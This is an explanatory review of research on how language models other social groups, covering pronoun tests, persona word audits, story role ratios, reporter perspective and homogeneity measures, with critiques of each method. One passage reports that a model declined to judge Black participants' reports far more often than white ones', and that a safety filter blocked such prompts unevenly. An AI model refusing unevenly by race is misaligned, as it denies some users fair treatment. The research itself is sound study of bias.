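Unlike the boys in Tajfel's experiments, who believed that they belonged to a group, a language model belongs to none. When a base model completes a sentence that begins "We are", "we" may be a firm of plumbers in one completion and an army in the next. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the work of Hu and colleagues, traces the models' us-and-them biases to the human writing in their training data.

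This objection is right about motives, but it doesn't apply to the sentences themselves. "Solidarity" and "hostility" are names for feelings, and none of these tests gives a reason to think that a model feels either one. Prama and colleagues accept this, and say they use the language of bias for brevity, meaning only that a reader would plausibly see bias in the same sentence if a person had written it.

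A more damaging problem is that "we" nearly always refers to people, while "they" can refer to anyone or anything, including shoes, tomatoes, and the creatures with "shimmering scales" in one of the sentences that Prama and colleagues collected. People also use the two openings for different purposes. A company that writes "We are" on its website is usually advertising itself, so much of the gap may come from self-promotion and have little to do with groups. Comparing "I am" with "She is" would help test this. If the gap were just as large, groups would probably not be the cause.

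Sentiment is also a poor measure of hostility. The classifier labelled a "we" sentence negative when it apologised for an inconvenience. "They are victims" is sad but usually sympathetic. A sentence that calls "them" wonderfully exotic would count as positive, though it is clearly othering.

Researchers have begun to measure hostility more directly. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) placed a model in simulated encounters with members of another group, such as at work or in a café, and had its responses rated for hostility on a five-point scale. When the researchers didn't interfere with the model, the average rating was 1.63, near the bottom of the scale.

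In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Mandarin "we" and "they" prompts to ten Chinese models. According to the version published in 2026, instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity (insulting or abusive wording) was more persistent, so a study that measured only sentiment would have understated the models' bias. Mandarin also has a separate written form of "they" for women, which allows a test of bias against a particular group that the English "they" can't provide. Several models produced more toxic text after the feminine form than after the default one.

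Text from many models, like text on the web, is somewhat more favourable after "we" than after "they", and the difference persists across topics, scoring methods and at least two languages. The evidence doesn't support describing this difference as loyalty or hatred. It also concerns only two parts of othering, the boundary between "us" and "them" and the lower value that writers place on "them". Because "they" on its own doesn't identify a group, the result can't show whether models treat some groups as outsiders more than others.

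One way to improve the test is to name the group and change only the pronoun. Hu and colleagues did this with GPT-2, comparing "As women, we are" with "As women, they are", and likewise for men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The gaps between "we" and "they" were about as large as without a named group. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) extends the idea to 165 identities and to openings such as "We deserve" and "We tend to". Its prompts take the form "Consider yourself liberals. They are so", where "they" could mean the liberals or their opponents.

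GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, but the objections don't explain away the difference it showed between "we" and "they". Both words referred to the same women, so the difference came from the point of view. Chatbots usually describe groups in the third person, so if newer models still show this difference, they will describe every group a little less warmly than its own members would.

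## Audits of how models describe a person from a named group

To find out which groups a model sets apart, researchers can ask it to describe a member of a named group. *Marked Personas*, which several later audits build on, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

The researchers combined five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary) to make 15 groups. They worded the request six ways and ran each wording 15 times, which gave 90 descriptions of each group from each model, or 2,700 in all. In one description, a white man has pale skin that reddens if he forgets his sunscreen. In another, an Asian woman's eyes "seem to hold the stories and secrets of my ancestry".

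### Finding the words that set a group apart

Most earlier tests began with a list of known stereotypes. *Marked Personas* instead compared how often each word appears in descriptions of a group and in descriptions of an unmarked group. It used white people and men as the unmarked groups, partly because Bailey and colleagues had found that web text treats men as the default.

Simply dividing one count by the other would favour rare words, since a word that occurs three times in one set of texts and never in the other has an infinite ratio. The researchers therefore used a method by Monroe and colleagues (2008), which adds a prior to both counts, based on how common the word is in the rest of the collection. For each word,

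$$\delta = \ln\frac{y_1 + a}{N_1 - y_1 - a} - \ln\frac{y_2 + a}{N_2 - y_2 - a}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1 + a} + \frac{1}{y_2 + a}}}$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the word's counts in the two sets of texts, $a$ is its prior count, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the total numbers of words, including the prior. The difference in log-odds, $\delta$, measures how strongly the word leans towards the first group, and $z$ compares that lean with its margin of error. A word counts as marked if $z$ is above 1.96.

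For a combined identity such as "Black woman", a word has to pass this test twice, once against the descriptions of white people and once against those of men. Suppose each set of texts has 10,000 words, the prior adds another 10,000, and the counts are as follows (all of them invented):

| Word | Prior | Black women | White people | Men | $z$ against white people | $z$ against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
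| strength | 10 | 30 | 5 | 8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| curly | 10 | 30 | 5 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| ebony | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the prior included, the counts for "strength" in the first comparison are 40 and 15, so $\delta$ is 0.98, the margin of error is 0.30 and $z$ is 3.2. The word passes both tests and goes on the list for Black women. "Curly" fails the second test because it is also fairly common in the descriptions of men. "Ebony" is even more skewed towards Black women than "strength", but it occurs only three times, which is too few to rule out chance.

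At this threshold, chance alone could let through about one word in 40 in a single comparison, so a few words on a long list may be flukes. Two other methods of finding distinctive words gave lists that overlapped a good deal with these. Some of the words that the researchers found were:

| Group | Marked words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, powerful, community |
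| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, silky, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, culture |
| Latino | vibrant, passionate, family, dancing |
| Nonbinary | gender, identity, norms, expectations |

The words for white people mostly describe colouring, such as freckles. Those for the other groups also describe looks, but many, such as "heritage", "culture" and "identity", concern the person's relationship to the group. Middle Eastern personas, for example, are described in terms of tradition.

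### Praise that sets people apart

None of the top words was negative. The researchers also used lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans to compare the generated descriptions with ones people had written for Kambhatla and colleagues. The generated descriptions of Black people contained more words from the Black list than the human-written ones did, but only non-negative words, such as "tall" and "athletic". "Criminal", "lazy" and "uneducated" never appeared in them, while people had used a wider range of words from the list.

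By this count, the models therefore stereotyped more than people did, but in more polite language. The count is a crude measure of stereotyping, though. GPT-3.5 used words from the list of stereotypes about Black people more often for white personas than for Black ones, because it also described white men as tall and athletic.

"Resilience" shows better than the words on the list how praise can set a group apart. The word implies hardship, even if the user asked only what the person is like. In these descriptions, it appeared mainly for Black women and other women of colour. *Marked Personas* argues that praising people for coping with hardship also makes the hardship seem normal. It cites research linking the "Strong Black Woman" ideal to psychological distress and poor health, but that research concerns women who live with the expectation and doesn't show that a chatbot's description harms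 anyone.

Some of the praise seems to contradict a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's text, "independent" was a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" only for Black personas. To explain why such praise can be a problem, the researchers cite the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people expect one another to say what is relevant. If someone introduces Ruth, the oldest person in her office, as "great with computers" but doesn't introduce any of her young colleagues that way, the compliment reminds everyone of the stereotype.

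Training may explain why the models were so complimentary. OpenAI had published a rubric for people who rated its models' answers. Its closest criterion to stereotyping was whether a text "Denigrates a protected class", which a text full of compliments would pass. But the rubric was for earlier models, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it reduced bias in these.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found much the same vocabulary in five newer open models, including "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several other groups. The models used fewer marked words when the prompt used a surname or an interview format instead of a plain label. They sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and nearly all of these answers were for Hispanic personas. Up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and social media profiles for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at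 most 0.8% for any other group. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worst on marked words, and the small OLMo 2 7B did best.

Questionnaires can reveal less flattering differences. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) assigned AI companions a race and had them fill in psychological questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness. Asian male companions scored higher on submissiveness than white male companions in all three models. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male companions scored higher on aggression than white male companions in the two open models, but not in GPT-5-nano.

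The researchers chose these traits to match Haslam's two forms of dehumanisation, with aggression standing for the animal-like form and submissiveness for the machine-like one. The match is loose, and aggression is also just an unkind trait, so these scores have the same problem as the emotion words that Bunce and colleagues criticised. The white personas' aggression scores also varied the most between models, so a gap in aggression may partly reflect an unusually gentle white persona.

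### "I respect and appreciate diversity"

The word lists show that descriptions differ, but asking for a self-description invites talk about identity. *Unequal Voices* tested whether identity also comes up where it has little to do with the conversation. It defines *discursive othering* as bringing up themes such as diversity and inclusion because a prompt mentions a marginalised identity, whether or not those themes are relevant.

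The researchers had four hypotheses. Compared with conversations involving other people, they expected those involving queer people to

1. mention diversity and inclusion more often,
2. discuss identity more often,
3. include more conflict, harassment or other bad experiences related to identity, and
4. cover a distinctly different set of topics.

One audit covered six open models in five settings: housing, medicine, work, letters of recommendation and everyday talk. In half of the prompts the model spoke as the person from the named group, and in the other half it spoke to or about them. In one example, the model played a landlord speaking to a prospective tenant who wanted to discuss his requirements. When the prompt called the tenant "a man", the landlord asked about the lease and parking. When it called him "a trans man", the landlord first promised a "welcoming and inclusive environment"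 and said, "I respect and appreciate diversity in all its forms".

To check the second hypothesis, the researchers asked another model whether each text referred to or implied the person's gender or sexuality. In the everyday setting, the model spoke as the person and answered questions about work, holidays and family. The percentages of "yes" verdicts for the largest version of each model were:

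| Model | Queer personas | Other personas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 29.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 19.0 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.4 | 4.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.5 | 0.4 | 40.1 |

The differences were much smaller, between 1 and 18 points, when the model talked to a queer friend instead of playing one. In letters of recommendation, the differences sometimes reversed. For example, Llama 3.3 mentioned the student's gender or sexuality in 24.6% of letters about queer students and 42.5% of letters about other students.

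The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that also judged its own answers. The researchers chose it after checking examples by hand and gave it four worked examples to follow. It may miss implied sexuality when the person is straight. In one of the paper's examples, a man talks about his "wonderful wife", which implies his sexuality as clearly as mentioning a boyfriend would. If the judge notices boyfriends but overlooks wives, the gap would look bigger than it is.

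The researchers tested the first hypothesis without a judge, by counting responses that contained a form of "respect", "diverse", "inclusive" or "fair". Depending on the model, these made up between 4% and 14% of responses about queer people and between 0.3% and 2.7% of responses about others. The gap was clear in every model, although most responses about queer people contained none of the four words.

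To test the fourth hypothesis, the judge listed the topics of each response, and the researchers measured how far the topics for queer personas diverged from those for other personas. Most of the differences were larger than expected by chance. In everyday talk, Llama 3.3's most frequent topics for both groups included family and holidays, but "identity", "coming out" and "pronouns" were among the top topics only for queer personas. When Gemma played a patient, pronouns, transition and hormone therapy were prominent only for queer patients. The researchers compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients about gender during visits for something else.

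Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, studied similar groups using the stereotype content model, which sorts groups by warmth and competence. They asked 97 people, along with GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 2, how society views seven groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 positioned the groups much as people did, although all three models gave higher ratings than people. The most common words people used for nonbinary people included "confused", "weird" and "brave", while GPT-3.5's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive".

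These questions test whether a model has learned society's stereotypes, which it can do without using them. Ostrow and Lopez therefore also asked for descriptions and stories. Scores for warmth and competence differed less clearly in these texts, but a nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood", and villagers condemned a bisexual character as a threat to their morals. All three models often used words about struggle when writing about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. Sympathy had apparently replaced contempt in the models' text, but the stories still centered on these characters being outsiders.

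### Does naming the group cause the difference?

The most serious objection to these audits is that the prompt names the identity. A user who writes "a queer man" when "a man" would do has chosen to mention it. By Grice's principle of relevance, a cooperative writer should assume that the detail matters and use it. On this view, the landlord's talk of inclusion is only a response to that hint.

If so, other labels should work as hints too. People rarely say that a man is straight, so "a straight man" should lead a cooperative writer to discuss his being straight.

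Some audits also named the majority group in their prompts. *Marked Personas* named a race in every prompt that combined race and gender, including those for white men. The label "white" had an effect, since words such as "caucasian" and "european" appeared, but the white personas were not described as having a heritage. Ostrow and Lopez asked for stories about heterosexual characters, and the most distinctive words in those stories included "family", "laughter" and "coffee".

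*Unequal Voices* used 12 phrases for people who aren't queer. Three were plain ("man", "woman" and "person"), and the other nine added "straight", "cis" or "cisgender". In one pair of examples, the model played a supervisor talking about poor performance. It asked a "genderqueer woman" about her pronouns, but talked to a "straight woman" only about her work.

The published scores combine all 12 phrases, so they don't show the rate for the nine labelled phrases alone, but they do limit how high it could be. If every phrase produced the same number of responses, and the plain phrases never led to a mention of gender or sexuality, the rate for labelled phrases would be 12/9 of the combined rate. For Llama 3.3 in everyday talk, that maximum is 29.7% × 12/9, or about 40%, compared with 87% for queer personas. For Gemma, it is about 5%, compared with 60%.

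Naming an identity may therefore explain much of the difference in Llama 3.3 but very little in Gemma. If the judge has a blind spot about wives, it affects this calculation too. The letters of recommendation also suggest that a label such as "cisgender" can draw comment in some settings, unless the judge was only reacting to "he" and "she".

The two kinds of label also aren't equally informative. Most people are straight, so a writer learns little from the word "straight", while a queer man may have more to say about his sexuality because other people have made an issue of it. Naming alone doesn't explain the gap, but a fair amount of it could still reflect real differences in how people describe themselves. To find out how much, researchers would need to ask queer people the same questions about work, holidays and family.

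Results obtained with labels may also not hold for other cues to identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male", and found that the choice of cue changed the conclusions about bias.

### When the usual default is the odd one out

Men are the default person in much English text, but not the default nurse. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short, realistic love story about a nurse. In some runs the story had to begin "At the altar, the nurse and", followed by "his partner" or "her partner". Three other models then judged about 200 stories of each kind. Their average scores, which correspond roughly to the share of stories, were:

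| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 73% | 99% | 0% |
| "his partner" | 87% | 12% | 68% | 20% |
| "her partner" | 1% | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The word "partner" appears in both openings, so it can't explain why only male nurses were often in same-sex couples. The objection about naming is also weaker here, because a writer has to use some pronoun and "his" is hardly a special hint. After "his partner", some stories introduced a male main character and made the nurse a different character, who was a woman.

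A group can therefore be the default in general and marked in a particular job. Models can also stereotype a group where it is the default. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) audited the fictional workers that four models generated for 41 occupations. The models exaggerated men's share most in manual jobs such as truck driver, construction worker and electrician. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, the ten most common marked words for white men included "beer", "computer" and "straightforward", and those for white women included "yoga".

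These stereotypes differ from the ones about other groups. None of the ten words for white men refers to race, culture or ancestry, while the list for each of the other groups of men contains words such as "heritage", "african" or "latin". A white man who likes beer is a cliché, but he is described as a man with a hobby, not as a representative of white people.

### Whose word counts

Most of these audits used models that are now old. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it measured trust in what a person reports rather than how a model describes that person. The title adapts a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its population.

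In the experiment, a model had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant also drew a chip and reported its colour, and the model had to state the probability that such reports were true. An answer of 0.5 meant the report was worthless as evidence. The researchers changed only the description of the participant. The 22 versions included "a Black male professor", "a white elementary school girl" and, as a placebo, someone "who is left-handed".

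With GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort, the model declined to assess Black participants, answering exactly 0.5, in 46% of sessions, compared with 9% for white participants. When it did assess them, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions in which the model declines and $d$ is its average trust in the rest, the overall trust is

$$(1 - \pi)\,d + \frac{\pi}{2}$$

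This comes to 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones. Reports were actually true 80% of the time for everyone. An auditor who left out the sessions where the model declined would conclude that it favoured Black participants.

The different descriptions also help answer the objection about naming. Models declined more often for a participant with an irrelevant detail, such as being left-handed, than for one with no description, so mentioning any trait has some effect, but race could have a much larger one. In the paper's sharpest contrast, a model discarded reports from a Black schoolboy in 77% of sessions, from a white schoolboy in 17%, and from a participant with no description in 13%. The rate for the white schoolboy was close to the rate with no description, as one would expect of an unmarked group.

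Several models did not show this pattern. Claude Opus 5 never declined and gave Black participants slightly more trust. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant racial difference in the main comparison, and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra declined white participants somewhat more often than Black ones. A safety filter blocked 66% of prompts with a Black participant and 41% of those with a white one before Claude Fable 5.1 could answer.

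The models' responses also seemed to depend more on the particular word used than on the group it names. When Luna declined to assess a "Black" participant in English, it mentioned race as a reason 65% of the time. In Spanish, it did so 70% of the time for *afrodescendiente* but never for *negro*.

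## Audits of who gets the leading part and whose viewpoint is taken

A prompt that asks for "an Asian woman" or "a queer man" may itself lead the model to write about identity. Researchers can avoid this by letting the model choose its own characters and then checking who appears and in which role. Checking roles can also reveal unequal treatment that lists of marked words miss, since a story can describe a character kindly in every sentence and still make her the one who needs help.

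*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 short stories from five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The prompts covered 50 everyday situations in the United States, at school, at work, or among friends, siblings and couples. Each situation had one version with no ranking between characters (for example, "an American student who excels in science class") and another that put one character above another ("an American star student who mentors a struggling student"). No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexuality, and each model answered each prompt 1,000 times.

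### Who appears

The researchers used the unranked prompts to measure omission. Their representation ratio divides a group's share of the characters by its share of the population:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = \frac{p(\text{group in the stories})}{p(\text{group in the population})}$$

PaLM 2's stories about relationships had the largest share of White characters, at 84.1%, which is 1.42 times the White share of the US population in 2021 (59.3%). The smallest share in any set of stories was 71.0%, or 1.20 times the population share. For the other racial groups, the median of this ratio across the five models ranged from 0.22 (Middle Eastern and North African characters at work) to 0.66 (Pacific Islanders at work). More than 97% of the romantic couples were a man and a woman. Women appeared slightly more often than their share of the population.

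### Who helps whom

The ranked prompts measure subordination, which is how often a group gets the weaker role compared with the stronger one:

$$R_{\text{sub}} = \frac{p(\text{group} \mid \text{subordinate role})}{p(\text{group} \mid \text{dominant role})}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the group's members are more often the ones who need help. The counts for some common names in the school stories show how this works:

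| Name | Only student | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37.3 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 0.4 |

The five models wrote 75,000 stories in which a star student helps a struggling one. Maria was the struggling student in 18.1% of them and the star in 0.49%, a ratio of about 37 to 1. Priya is an exception, and all of her appearances as the star came from PaLM 2.

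The ratios for whole groups are much smaller than those for single names. A later version of the paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, reports that Asian men had a median ratio of 7.70 at school, but their ratio at work was not distinguishable from 1. Asian women, by contrast, had a ratio of 0.45 at school and 3.75 at work. White women had the lowest ratio at school (0.25), and White men had the lowest at work (0.69). In every combination of model and setting, White men or White women held the dominant role more often than the subordinate one.

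The paper's most striking claim is that minority characters are up to thousands of times more likely to be subordinate than dominant. This comes from a further measure, which covers names strongly linked to one group. Shieh and colleagues calculated the ratio of subordinate to dominant characters for names above every possible cut-off, from 1% to 100% likely to belong to the group, and took the median. For Latino boys and men in Claude 2.0's school stories, the result was 1,308.6. They also report that Claude made "Juan" a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once, so one more star called Juan would halve the ratio for that name. The bias against minority characters is clear, but the size of such ratios means little.

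A simpler count is more convincing. Of the 120 combinations of model, setting, gender and minority group, 104 had a ratio above 1. Only one of the 30 combinations for White characters did.

### The foreigner who needs help

The researchers also read a sample of the stories. The most common stereotype they found for Latino, Asian and Middle Eastern characters was the "perpetual foreigner", a person treated as a newcomer no matter where they were born. In a story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language, until John tutors her. In ChatGPT 4's story, a "cantankerous" Ahmed from Cairo needs Charlie's help with both engineering and English. In PaLM 2's story, John helps Priya adjust to American work culture, and she is grateful.

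A character can have the leading part and still be othered. In one ChatGPT 4 story, a Native American character called Dale teaches his friend Jon, a New Yorker, to make dreamcatchers and tells stories of his own ancestors. Of the 19 stories in which a character described as Native American had the dominant role, 18 were about teaching an old-fashioned hobby. All 19 would count as favourable in the subordination ratio.

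The wording of the prompts may explain part of the perpetual foreigner result. In the paper's examples, "American" describes only the dominant character. A writer who reads that "an American software developer" mentors "a new employee" might conclude, by Grice's principle of relevance, that the employee comes from somewhere else. Asking for a star student who mentors a struggling American student would help test this.

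In the stories about work, characters named Jamal needed help 154 times and gave it once. Nationality doesn't explain this, because the name is common among Black Americans and hardly suggests a foreigner. The order of the characters might explain some of it. The example prompts introduce the helper first, so a model may use its most likely name there and then need a different one for the person being helped. White would still be the default, but that would be a weaker finding than a tendency to cast minorities as the ones who need help.

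### Guessing race from a first name

About nine in ten of the stories' characters had only a first name. Shieh and colleagues estimated race from Florida's voter registration records, which contain the names and self-reported race of 27 million people. In these records, 88.0% of people called John are White, so each John in a story counted as 0.88 of a White character and 0.12 of a character from other groups.

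This is fairer than counting every John as White, but it treats a fictional John like a random voter from Florida. If nothing else in the story indicates his race, many readers will assume he is White. The method would then credit the models with minority characters whom no reader would notice, and the figures would understate how often the models leave minority characters out.

Other errors are harder to predict. The Florida records have no separate category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so the researchers estimated these from the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country. Almost no names in the stories had more than a 10% chance of belonging to a Native American, which may be partly because few first names are distinctive enough. The method would miss a Native American character called James, so it can't really show how often the models leave Native Americans out.

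Gender is easier to identify because most stories contain pronouns, but pronouns can mislead too. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), which studied main characters in 106 occupations, found that a "she" may refer to a minor character and that a first-person story may contain no pronoun for its narrator. The study used names to identify gender instead.

### Newer models

The later version of *Laissez-Faire Harms* uses the same stories from 2023, so it doesn't show whether newer models behave this way. Repeating the experiment would be difficult because models now favour different names. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found an "Elias" in 26.5% of 20,000 generated stories and an "Elara" in 13.1%. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found names such as "Zorion" and "Thalric" in speculative fiction. Voter records are unlikely to link these names to any race.

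In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) traced two recurring characters, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, through hundreds of AI-generated documents, where they appear as volcano experts, astronauts and thriller heroes. An audit of first names alone would miss Chen's Chinese surname. These examples suggest that newer models may give impressive roles to characters with Latino or Asian surnames more readily than models from 2023 did, but they don't show who is cast as the struggling student.

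*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) provides better recent evidence on omission by gender. It covers 23,800 stories about animals by six recent models, and about 41% of the stories had a masculine character. According to the University of Washington (2026), the share was 65% for GPT-5.1 and 63% for Gemini, while no model made more than 4% of its animals female. Olmo had the smallest share of masculine animals, at 12%, but 85% of its animals were neutral ("the bird" or "it"), so only about 3% were female.

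In the 2023 stories about people, women were slightly over-represented. It seems a model can include plenty of women among its human characters and still make an animal male when it gives the animal a sex. This fits the male default that Bailey and colleagues found in web text. It also shows why reducing the number of male characters doesn't necessarily give more parts to anyone else.

Other tests of recent models measure which traits go together rather than who gets the leading part, but they give little reason to assume the problem has disappeared. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) scored models on 16 kinds of bias in the personas they invented, and GPT-5 did worse on average than GPT-4o (0.95 against 0.68, where lower is better). Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) found harmful associations in open-ended stories by every model they tested, and the associations varied with the prompt's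 language.

### Reporters who are at home only in America

A text can also set people apart through its narrator. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked models to write interviews between a reporter and local people in one of ten countries. The 4,000 prompts specified the country and the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation, but not where the reporter came from. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider.

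The five models that wrote the interviews were GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek. The percentages of interviews with an outsider's perspective were:

| Country | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 21 | 11 |
| India | 19 | 51 | 36 |
| China | 42 | 52 | 47 |
| Pakistan | 42 | 59 | 48 |
| Russia | 42 | 62 | 53 |
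| United Arab Emirates | 49 | 67 | 59 |
| Mexico | 57 | 64 | 61 |
| Cuba | 52 | 70 | 61 |
| Zambia | 53 | 68 | 61 |
| Papua New Guinea | 73 | 94 | 83 |

Every model's reporter, including those of the two Chinese models, was an outsider least often in the United States. Qwen's reporter was an outsider in 45% of the interviews in China and 9% of those in the United States. So, at least in English, a model's country of origin doesn't determine where its reporter is an insider.

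The interviews also differed in vocabulary. Using the same log-odds method as *Marked Personas*, Wan and colleagues found that "individualism" and "inclusion" were distinctive of the American interviews. Distinctive words for China included "lantern" and "piety", and those for Papua New Guinea "tribes", "feathers" and "ceremonial". In their examples, the reporter asks Americans what they think about their own choices, but asks people in China and Pakistan about tradition and how it fares in modern life. Every prompt named a country, including the American ones, so naming a country can't by itself explain the contrast.

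Some of the figures are less stable than they appear in the table. A later experiment used a subset of 500 prompts, in which Qwen's figure for India was 47% instead of 19%. Chance is unlikely to cause such a large change, even with only about 50 interviews per country. The United States still had the lowest figure for every model, so the gap between it and the other nine countries is more reliable than the order of those nine.

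The judge's ratings may also be unreliable. Wan and colleagues chose o4-mini as the judge because it agreed most closely with two human annotators, but it may share the biases of the models it was judging. It might treat a question about individualism as ordinary conversation and a question about ancestral ceremonies as one a visitor would ask, even though a local journalist in Papua New Guinea could ask about ceremonies too. Running the judge on real interviews by local journalists would show how often it makes this mistake.

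An outsider's perspective isn't necessarily a fault. A reporter writing in English for foreign readers may reasonably ask for explanations, and pretending to be local without knowing the place would be misportrayal. Wan and colleagues object mainly to the inconsistency, and their remedies made the reporter more of an outsider in America too. The ten countries don't include Britain, Germany or Japan, so we can't tell from the results whether the models treat only America as home or rich countries in general.

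### Descriptions that users never see

Some evidence on other rich countries comes from image generators. Several commercial systems first have a language model rewrite a request, such as "a living room", in more detail. Users usually can't turn this off, and on the ordinary websites they don't see the new wording. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewritten prompts of DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5.

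They began with 280 everyday prompts in English that named no place. They then added a country or region and translated each prompt into a language spoken there, for 31 combinations of place and language. Their markedness score measures how far naming the place changes the rewritten text:

$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(\text{rewritten default}, \text{rewritten version for the place})$$

The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, and Britain had the next lowest. When given "a living room", the systems therefore produced something close to "a living room in the United States". Finland had the highest score, up to 0.47, followed by places in the Middle East and North Africa.

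The default prompts were in English and most of the others were not, so language may explain some of the differences. It can't explain all of them, because Germany came third, with its German prompts closer to the default than the English prompts for Australia and India.

A high markedness score isn't bad in itself, since a living room in Finland may well look different. The researchers therefore also measured flattening, by averaging the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place with the share of prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 18% of the vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of the prompts contain one of the ten words, the score is 0.54.

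The models flattened Switzerland and Finland the most. Their ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96% of the prompts. Finland got snow even when the prompt was about politics or advertising. Egypt got pyramids, and Mexico got sombreros and cacti. The models can thus reduce a rich European country to a few clichés as readily as a poor one, which is hard to explain by contempt or low status. A better explanation seems to be that a place gets a label because it isn't the default.

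To test whether the rewriting changes the pictures, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking countries to two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Both models produced more flattened pictures from the rewritten prompts. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of Britain, only after rewriting. India was a partial exception, because the image models already put bindis and curry in pictures from the original prompts, though the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

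## Measurements of how alike a group's members are made to seem

A language model can make a group's members seem alike by giving them all much the same story, just as putting snow in every Finnish scene makes Finland look uniform. When a model writes about some groups with less variety than about others, researchers call it homogeneity bias. People similarly tend to see some groups as more uniform than others. Researchers can measure this bias without a list of stereotypes, and flattering stories count as much as insulting ones. But it is hard to measure well, and two of the three researchers who first tested for it soon came to doubt their own method.

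### 52,000 short texts

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about Americans. The prompts combined four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and 13 kinds of text, from biographies to horror stories. A typical prompt was "Write a 30-word story about an Asian American woman". The model answered each of the 104 prompts 500 times.

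The researchers turned the texts into embeddings with BERT, an older language model, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt. They then put the scores on a scale where 0 is the overall average and 1 is a standard deviation. A higher score means that the texts are more alike:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Asian Americans | 0.10 | 0.11 |
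| Hispanic Americans | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| White Americans | −0.21 | −0.21 |

Compared with texts about White Americans, those about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike, those about Asian Americans 0.31 and those about Hispanic Americans 0.18. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. The gap between texts about women and texts about men was only 0.037 standard deviations, or 51% by the same calculation, and nearly all of it came from texts about Hispanic Americans.

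To check that a shared group name wasn't raising the similarity, the researchers deleted every word for race and gender and measured again. The racial gaps hardly changed (0.34, 0.28 and 0.18), but the gender gap doubled to 0.073. Texts about all three minorities were also more alike under six other ways of making the embeddings. The gender results varied, and under some of these methods, texts about White and Asian American men were more alike than those about women.

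### Thirteen million comparisons

The 500 answers to each prompt make 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, so the whole experiment has almost 13 million similarity scores. The paper treats these scores as separate observations, adjusting only for some kinds of text being more uniform than others. This is why the gap for African Americans has a $t$ value of 509, far above the usual significance threshold of about 2.

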